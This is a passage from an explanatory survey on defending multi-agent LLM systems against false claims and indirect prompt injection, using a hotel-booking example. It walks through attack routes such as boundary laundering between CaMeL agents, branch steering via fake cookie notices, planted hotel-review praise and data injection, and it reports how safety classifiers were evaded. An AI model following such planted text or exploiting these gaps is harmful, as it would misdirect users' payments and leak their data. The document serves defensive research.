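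### When agents publish what they believe

In TIDE, a false claim circulates only in messages. Agents that write to the web can also publish the claim on pages that other agents later find by search, which makes its source harder to trace. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* tested this with groups of six agents and a simulated web. One agent promoted an invented claim, for example that Amazon has an internal division called Project Bindweed. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched the web, exchanged messages, updated a private memory and accepted the claim, rejected it or remained uncertain. Every agent that accepted the claim then published an article supporting it.

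The researchers tested ten models on 540 invented claims. When asked directly, the models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted an average of 35.1% with Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% with Claude Opus 5, 50.4% with GPT-5.5 and 94.5% with Qwen3-32B.

In one run on the Bindweed claim, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 was uncertain in the first round because only one source mentioned the division. In the second round, its search returned two articles that did. Agents in the experiment had written both, but the agent described them as "two independent sources", accepted the claim and published a third article. Its standard of evidence was reasonable, but it could not see who had written the articles.

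For at least one model, Qwen3-8B, repetition was not the main cause of acceptance. In a test without any discussion, it accepted the fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. In the full experiment, acceptance barely changed when the honest agents published nothing (83.1% instead of 84.4%). The paper does not report these tests for the Claude models or GPT-5.5, which were more often uncertain and may depend more on seeing a claim twice.

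The simulated web also made the claims unusually hard to refute. Its genuine pages covered related subjects but never mentioned the invented names, so a search could not find a contradiction. A correct page often exists, however, for an ordinary false claim, such as a wrong price for a real hotel.

Stopping the source did little. When the promoting agent fell silent halfway through, average acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point for both models tested, because the articles and the agents' memories remained. The researchers then compared four remedies with Qwen3-8B, for which acceptance without any remedy was 84.4%:

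| Remedy | Acceptance after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on genuine pages | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim, added halfway | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false, sent halfway | 27.8% |

The label recorded provenance correctly but had almost no effect, because the official pages did not address the claim. The two remedies that worked best both need someone who already knows the claim is false, so they can correct an error but not detect it.

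### Correcting messages between agents

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGUS, which is designed to find false statements in agents' messages and rewrite them before the messages reach their recipients. ARGUS adds a corrective agent that monitors a limited number of the channels between agents.

In the first round, ARGUS has no messages to analyse, so it chooses channels by their position in the network. Its score for a channel e is

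Score(e) = (1/N) Σ σᵢⱼ(e) / σᵢⱼ

where σᵢⱼ is the number of shortest routes from agent i to agent j, σᵢⱼ(e) is the number of those that use channel e, the sum covers all pairs of agents, and N scales the result. Channels that carry many routes score highest. In a simple hub-and-spoke system, every channel gets the same score, so this step would not help ARGUS choose.

The corrective agent reads each message on its channels sentence by sentence, checks doubtful statements against its parametric knowledge and writes a correction meant to persuade the recipient. It also guesses what false conclusion the statements are meant to support. After each round, ARGUS moves to the channels whose messages are closest in meaning to the suspected conclusion, while also considering each channel's traffic and position.

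The researchers tested ARGUS on MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks with prepared false arguments. They placed the arguments in one agent's system prompt, in a document database that all the agents shared, or in one agent's tool. A language model scored how far the final answer supported the false conclusion, from 0 to 10, and whether the system had completed the task. The table averages the published results for four models, all from 2024 or early 2025:

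| Where the false arguments were | False-conclusion score | With ARGUS | Tasks completed | With ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4.9 | 3.5 | 68% | 75% |
| Shared documents | 4.9 | 3.9 | 70% | 75% |
| Tool | 4.3 | 2.8 | 75% | 84% |

On average, ARGUS lowered the score by about 28%, but the score stayed above the 1.28 of systems without any false arguments. ARGUS helped least when the falsehood was in shared documents, the case most like a web search, perhaps because any agent could retrieve it again after a correction.

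Li, Mi and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts what a model learned in training, and acknowledge that time-sensitive facts from outside would need other defences. ARGUS could correct a report that Paris is in Belgium, but neither it nor the warning in the MINT study can help with next month's room rate.

### What an agent without search can check

A planner that cannot open the hotel's page can still check whether the searching agent's report is consistent. The nightly price multiplied by the number of nights should equal the total, and the dates should match the conference. These checks catch mistakes and careless fabrications, but they miss the false price because the report can be consistent at either 140 or 210 euros a night.

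Citations let the planner count the sources behind a set of claims. If three claims cite the same address, they have one source. The planner cannot tell from the citations alone whether the page supports the claims or whether two different addresses carry copies of the same text.

Citations also tend to disappear as agents rewrite one another's reports. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes labeling each claim with its source, its evidence, whether that evidence supports the claim, and which agents have passed it on. In the paper's experiments, this helped agents preserve a claim's meaning and origin. Some systems use such labels to restrict what an agent may do, but this framework doesn't block or verify claims. The planner could use the labels to see that the price comes from only one page, but they wouldn't show it that the page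 is wrong.

The record also has to be reliable. If the searching agent writes it, the record is one more statement from that agent, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing authenticates the source. The program that fetches the pages could write the record instead. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that no benchmark it examined tests the complete chain from source to final answer, and that the systems it reviewed do not establish that their records are protected against tampering.

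Quoted passages allow a stronger check, because a program can compare them with the stored page. The main evidence that this check is useful comes from older research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave judges a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. In one arrangement, two models that had the story argued for opposite answers. In the other, called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

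| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A planner that relies on one searching agent is like the judge with one adviser, except that a searching agent normally tries to be accurate rather than argue for an assigned answer. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with one adviser. Fluency is therefore not a sign that a single searching agent's report is right.

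The language-model judge was less accurate in both arrangements without the verified quotations, because a model arguing for the wrong answer could invent a story to support it. The judge was most accurate when it was given quotations without arguments. It sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to, so a program that removes them may be safer than one that only marks them.

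Verification proves less on the web than it did in these experiments. The questions were about the story, so an exact quotation from it always established a fact about the story. A quotation of "140 euros" from the hotel's page would also pass verification, but it would prove only that the page lists that price. Quoting can also bring a planted instruction into the planner's context that a paraphrase would have left out.

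A second agent that searches for evidence against the first report would come closer to Khan and colleagues' debate. Whether the planner could then pick the right side depends partly on its own ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who were less capable than the debaters but had no less access to documents. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges were selected so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

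Weaker models gained less consistently. When the researchers supplied no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not a significant change), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These figures suggest that a designer who uses a weak model as the final judge to save money could lose the benefit of having two sides. They do not predict how a planner would do, because a planner may be the most capable agent and still lack information, as in Anthropic's research system.

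Adding judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it during discussion in 16.5% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Mixed panels may therefore lose fewer correct minority views, but if every judge has read the same searching agent's report, their agreement still depends on one source.

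## Limiting what agents exposed to the web can do

No check on a report catches every planted instruction or false claim, so a designer can also limit the harm that hostile text can do if it gets through. One way is to withhold search from an agent, since the agent cannot follow planted instructions that it never receives.

But the OMNI-LEAK experiment showed that injected text can also reach an agent through another agent's message. Security therefore depends on both which agent has the search tool and what that agent's reports can contain.

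### Three abilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, if an agent reads hostile pages and can send messages but has no access to private data, an attacker can't use it to steal any.

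Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea from theft to harmful actions. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. Each session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

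One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details. To limit the third property, it asks the user to confirm every reservation or deposit. It also opens only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it composed itself, because a web address can carry private data to the server that receives it. Data could leak the same way in the hotel system, where the searching agent reads hostile pages and sends requests to outside servers, so the planner should not include the user's passport or card number in its instructions to that agent.

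Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that outward communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for ChatGPT, does this by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages and switching off deep research and agent mode. OpenAI warns that the results may be out of date and that planted text can still make an answer wrong. In a hotel search, for example, the setting could protect the user's data but return an outdated room rate.

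Every agent in a multi-agent system can follow the Rule of Two while the system as a whole breaks it. The searching agent reads untrusted pages and sends web requests, but has no private data. The planner knows the user's details, but neither reads pages nor acts outside the system. The payment agent can use the card and make payments, but receives only the planner's messages. Each agent has at most two of the properties, yet text from a hotel's page can pass from the searching agent to the planner and influence a payment. Chu describes this as harm from combining authorised actions, and points out that a defence at one component misses attacks that go through another.

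The rule therefore has to treat an agent as exposed to the web if it receives free text from a web-reading agent, whether directly or through other agents. The payment agent then has all three properties. The designer can either have a person supervise it or change what the messages can contain.

### A planner that never reads the page

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The program, or controller, runs the tools and moves material between the models. A hotel booking would go as follows:

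1. The user asks for the cheapest hotel near the venue, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for a search. The controller runs it and stores the pages under a label such as $PAGES. It gives the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the cheapest hotel in $PAGES. The controller inserts the pages, receives the answer and stores it as $HOTEL.
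4. The privileged model orders a booking at $HOTEL, and the controller fills in the name.

A planted passage cannot add a second payment, because the model that chooses the steps never receives the passage. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that an injection cannot add a tool call in a formal model of this pattern.

This guarantee assumes that the user's request contains no hostile text, which may not be true if the user has pasted in part of a web page. It also assumes that the controller never passes the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, for answers chosen from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check them against that set. He himself called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake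 can undo the protection.

The pattern also does not protect the contents of the labels. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from Google DeepMind in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so that the assistant follows the planned steps exactly but sends the document to the attacker. In the hotel case, a planted passage could put the wrong hotel in $HOTEL.

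### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this problem by tracking where each value came from. The planner first writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, before any outside data arrives. For the hotel, the program might amount to this:

```
pages  = search_hotels(venue, dates)
offers = read(pages, fields: hotel, price)
best   = the offer with the lowest price
pay(best.hotel, best.price × nights)
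```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. It calls the search tool and has the quarantined model extract the hotels and prices. It also gives every value tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, that record the value's source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so the total price in the last line carries the tag of the web page.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written in ordinary code. An email policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others. A payment policy might allow payments only to hotels registered with a particular booking service, up to the user's budget. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the policies limit what the program can do with that value.

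CaMeL thus guarantees that web text cannot add steps to the program and that no tool call can violate a policy. The second guarantee is only as good as the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that frequent requests for approval may tire users into accepting everything.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. All the systems in this table ran on GPT-4o mini:

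| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| ProtectAI, an input classifier | 40.64% | 6.84% |
| PIGuard, an input classifier | 43.33% | 0.85% |
| Progent, permission checks on tool calls | 63.42% | 7.17% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0.00% |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended system. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, however, and CaMeL's planner must write a correct program without seeing any data, which is difficult. The drop in completed tasks is smaller with stronger models.

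Injected false data is harder to stop than injected commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that planted misleading data and did not need to change the agent's plan. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's separation but no policies. Normal tracking and policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. A strict mode lowered it to 0% by also tracking indirect influence, such as a web page determining which of two trusted amounts the program uses. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark. A policy that forbade any payment influenced by a web page would also block every legitimate hotel booking based on a web price.

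In the formal analysis of the dual-model pattern, tags kept private notes from reaching the attacker through a permitted message. But an attacker who could see the contents of blocked requests still learned about the notes. Revealing only which tool the system had refused to use was harmless.

### When one secure agent calls another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee does not automatically extend to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

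The database agent retrieved the records, and the orchestrator had its quarantined model summarise them. The planted text did not change either agent's program. The orchestrator then put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated this message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted input and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

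They also proved that almost any hierarchy of agents that exchange free-text messages has such a weakness. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result on. If the system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, then some harmless request will put that data into an agent's instructions. The proof does not establish how often real requests do this.

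The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The interpreter ensures that the instruction does not depend on any tool's output. The data travels separately as named variables, with its tags, and the receiving agent's planner receives the names but not the contents. In the hotel system, the payment agent's planner would receive an instruction to pay the supplied amount to the supplied hotel. Its interpreter would fill in the hotel and amount while the program ran, and could still apply a payment policy to them.

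Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that distributes the tools among several agents. Its travel tasks, for example, have separate agents for hotels, restaurants and car rental. The table shows the attack success rate in 949 attacked runs for each model and design:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
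| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. Their low success rates are weak evidence of how dangerous boundary laundering is, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks that nobody designed to exploit it. GPT-5.5 resisted all the benchmark's attacks without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general resistance. Multi-CaMeL's design is better evidence for it than these results, because planted text cannot give an agent instructions if it never enters the part of the message that the agent's planner reads.

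That argument holds only if the interpreter tracks every dependency, and the current one can miss some indirect ones. The argument also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Agents that write to a shared task record or message each other directly would need further rules.

To measure usefulness, the researchers ran 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which tests teams of agents on managing industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Dividing the messages therefore reduces the success rate only slightly in a system that already uses CaMeL.

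### AgentSys

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues introduced in February 2026, lets the main agent change its plan as results arrive. Before each tool call, the main agent declares the fields it wants back and their types, such as a hotel's name as text and its price as a number. A temporary worker agent with a fresh context receives the tool's raw output, the list of fields and a short record of previous calls, but not the user's request. The worker returns a small data object, and the system discards the worker's context.

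A worker can call more tools as needed. Before any call that could change something, such as one that sends a message or makes a purchase, a validator checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator is a language model that reads the request and the record of calls but none of the web text. If it rejects the call, another model strips the tool's output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

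The main agent reads the returned values, so it can look for another hotel if the first is full. But this also means AgentSys offers no guarantee like CaMeL's, because a field for a hotel's name can contain an instruction. The format check could also be stricter, since the main agent accepts any parseable object and treats the declared types as guidance. The validator is a model, so it can make mistakes, and it does not examine the main agent's own calls.

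In the AgentDojo comparison, AgentSys let through 0.78% of attacks and completed slightly more tasks than the undefended system. Most of the protection came from isolating the workers. The attack success rate was 2.19% with isolated workers alone and 8.62% with only the validator and the cleaning step. Cleaning every tool output lowered the rate to 0.18%, but the share of tasks completed fell to 50.85%, probably because the cleaning also removed useful information.

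Isolation helps partly because an ordinary agent rereads a planted instruction at every later step. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, instructions that arrived with the first call succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for the second and 5.88% for the third. AgentSys discards the text containing the instruction after one step. It used about four times as many tokens as the undefended system, while CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

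Wen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the design. An attack written by hand succeeded 1.43% of the time, and a program that revised its attacks after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. These rates are low, but the tests used one small model and a fairly simple attacking program. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed how much a better-trained attacker can change such results.

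### What a typed field can carry

A price returned as a number cannot contain an instruction, and neither can a yes or a no. If every field has a fixed set of possible values, the number of different reports a compromised searching agent can send is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

where mᵢ is the number of values that field i allows. Suppose the fields are one of three hotels, a whole-number price from 50 to 500 euros, and whether breakfast is included. The agent can then send 3 × 451 × 2, or 2,706, different reports. An attacker can choose among them, but none asks the planner to send an email. A free-text field permits vastly more reports, including ones that contain instructions. The check on the values has to be an ordinary program, since a model that had read the page could be persuaded to ignore the limits.

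Typed fields also exclude facts that nobody expected to need. A form for hotels and prices has no place to report that the tram to the venue will not run. A free-text field would let that fact through, along with any planted instruction. A yes-or-no field for transport problems would be safer, but the designer would have to think of it in advance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such fields are hard to specify for exploratory tasks. Typed fields therefore worsen the omissions that HiddenBench measured among agents that could write freely.

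With typed fields, a program can still check the searching agent's quotations, because it can report the result to the planner as a yes or no, without any of the page's text.

### Permission checks outside the model

A permission check is a program that allows or blocks an agent's calls to a tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The payment agent's access to the card is such a credential. A check can restrict each payment to the hotel, amount and dates of the current booking, regardless of what the agent believes.

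Unlike CaMeL, a permission check such as Progent can work with an ordinary agent. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 7.17% and left the number of completed tasks almost unchanged. Progent does not separate the planner from untrusted text, so the agent can still misuse any call that the rules allow.

Checks can also run in the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar et al., 2026) presents Argus, a monitor that compares an agent's file and network operations with the user's request. It is unrelated to the ARGUS that corrects agents' messages. When the monitor detects a violation, it stops only that operation and notifies the agent, which can then find another way to complete the task. In tests on four models, it blocked between 61.1% and 100% of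 attacks, with a mean of 74.1%, and the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness.

Argus is better suited to agents that run programs than to the hotel system. The operating system can detect that an agent has opened a file of passwords, but fraudulent and honest bookings may both appear as connections to the same payment company. A check for bookings belongs in the payment service, where the hotel's name and the amount are available.

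### Asking the user

Meta's rule and CaMeL's policies both fall back on human approval. In 2023 Willison predicted that this would fail because users would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the prediction. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

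An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people might take more care with their own money. But the decline within sessions suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive, and a system that asks about every search and page would have this effect before it asked about a payment.

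Users reject whole plans more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presents. The two rates are not directly comparable, since users may reject a plan because they dislike it. Still, the hotel system would probably do better to ask once, before payment, and show the hotel, dates, total price and cancellation terms together. The user might then notice a hotel across town or the wrong week, but would have no more reason than the planner to doubt a false price of 140 euros.

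### Input classifiers

Input classifiers screen retrieved text before or while an agent reads it. They are easy to add to an existing system, but they can mistake useful text for an attack. Both classifiers in Wen and colleagues' comparison lowered the share of completed tasks by at least 20 percentage points, even without an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 32.0% of tasks with a detector and 60.9% without one. Part of this drop comes from the AgentDojo benchmark, where some planted passages replace information that a task needs, so the agent could not finish the task even if it ignored the attack.

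The newest classifiers do much better in some tests. Anthropic's automatic mode combines a classifier that screens tool results with a second that examines each action. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.83% of the time with a comparable review of its actions and 19.03% without it. Claude's result is weak evidence about the classifiers, however, because the latest Claude models failed in only 0.09% of attempts without these safeguards, and the attacks had been prepared against an older Claude model.

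Determined attackers find more gaps. Apollo Research, a British safety company, wrote attacks to defeat the action classifier, which missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7%. Kashyap and colleagues cite tests in which reworded instructions got past commercial input classifiers up to 100% of the time. Willison objects to relying on such products because a filter that stops 95% of attacks leaves an attacker free to look for the other 5%. He accepts that automatic mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to keep dangerous tools and data out of an agent's reach.

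Designs that separate planning from reading are less exposed to adaptive attackers who search for wording that works. If the interpreter works correctly, a planted passage cannot add a step to a program written before the passage arrived, no matter how it is worded. These attackers have to look for programming mistakes or influence the data the program uses.

### An authorised payment for the wrong hotel

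Suppose the hotel system uses multi-CaMeL, and the user wants three nights for at most 550 euros. The payment policy allows one booking within that budget, at a registered hotel near the venue. One hotel's page lists a false price of 140 euros a night instead of the real 210, and an honest competitor charges 170.

If the first hotel's page also contains an instruction to pay an outside account, it has no effect, because the planner never reads it and the policy would block the payment anyway. But the program compares 140 with 170 and chooses the first hotel. The expected total of 420 euros is within the budget, so the policy permits the booking and a deposit. At checkout the hotel charges 630 euros, 120 more than the competitor would have charged. Web text added no steps to the plan, and every payment the system made was authorised.

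A limit on the card can catch some of these cases. If the hotel tried to charge all 630 euros at booking, the limit would block the charge. The user would keep the money but have no room, and the system would still need to find the correct price.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as branch steering, in which false data can determine which branch a fixed program takes. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent's plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices, which are part of ordinary browsing, and a fake notice in an advertisement used that step to lead the agent to a malicious website. They tested defences that compared different descriptions of the screen or consulted a second model, but neither kind guarantees protection.

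An attacker can also change an agent's recommendation, which may be all the user wants from it, without affecting any tool call. One AgentDojo attack hides a request in hotel reviews for the agent to praise a particular hotel. *DRIFT* (2025) and *AgentSentry* (2026) describe runs in which the agent made the right tool calls and then gave the planted recommendation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explicitly excludes this attack from its protection because the attack neither changes the planner's steps nor reveals private data.

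AgentDojo can also count harmless behaviour as a success for this attack. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent booked the hotel the user had asked for and quoted its reviews, which contained the planted praise for another hotel. The benchmark scored this as a successful attack because the answer contained the planted words. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, and no simple rule on data could distinguish quoting reviews from being persuaded by them.

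Meta likewise warns that the Rule of Two does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer. A fixed program can still check the price. Before paying, it could request a binding quote from the hotel's reservation system and stop if the quote differs from the price on the page. The planner can write this check in advance because false prices are foreseeable.

### The cost of a plan that cannot change

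In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most task failures under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL happened because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that another step was needed, but the program didn't include it. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something close, such as readings from a different period, and the parent's program continued. A hotel system could make the same mistake with room rates for the week after the conference.

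A planner can prepare for more situations by writing more branches. Foerster and colleagues used this approach for computer tasks, where the agent does not know in advance what will be on the screen. Their plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before every step, and it improved the performance of some small open models by up to 19%.

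Better planners should reduce this loss, as the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest, but they cannot remove all of it. In some tasks, such as paying whatever bills have arrived or following an online recipe, nobody can know the next step until the agent has read something. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* classifies more than a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data-dependent in this way. In research, too, one finding often determines the next search. Anthropic's research system would lose much of its value if the lead agent had to write every search in advance.

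Some researchers deliberately accept this trade-off. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper from IBM, Google, Microsoft and others whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The trade-off is reasonable for a payment, which follows a predictable course and can be hard to reverse, but poor for comparing neighbourhoods or reading about local transport, where mistakes do little harm and the useful facts are hard to predict.

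The hotel system can treat searching and booking differently. The searching agent can change its plan freely while it reads, provided it has no card, no private details and no way to instruct the payment agent. The booking can follow a fixed program that accepts only typed values. If the searching agent finds that the tram is not running, the controller can show this directly to the user, who can then ask for a hotel within walking distance. The planner then starts again from a trusted request, without having read the page. This takes some of the user's time and relies on them to judge whether the news about the tram is true.
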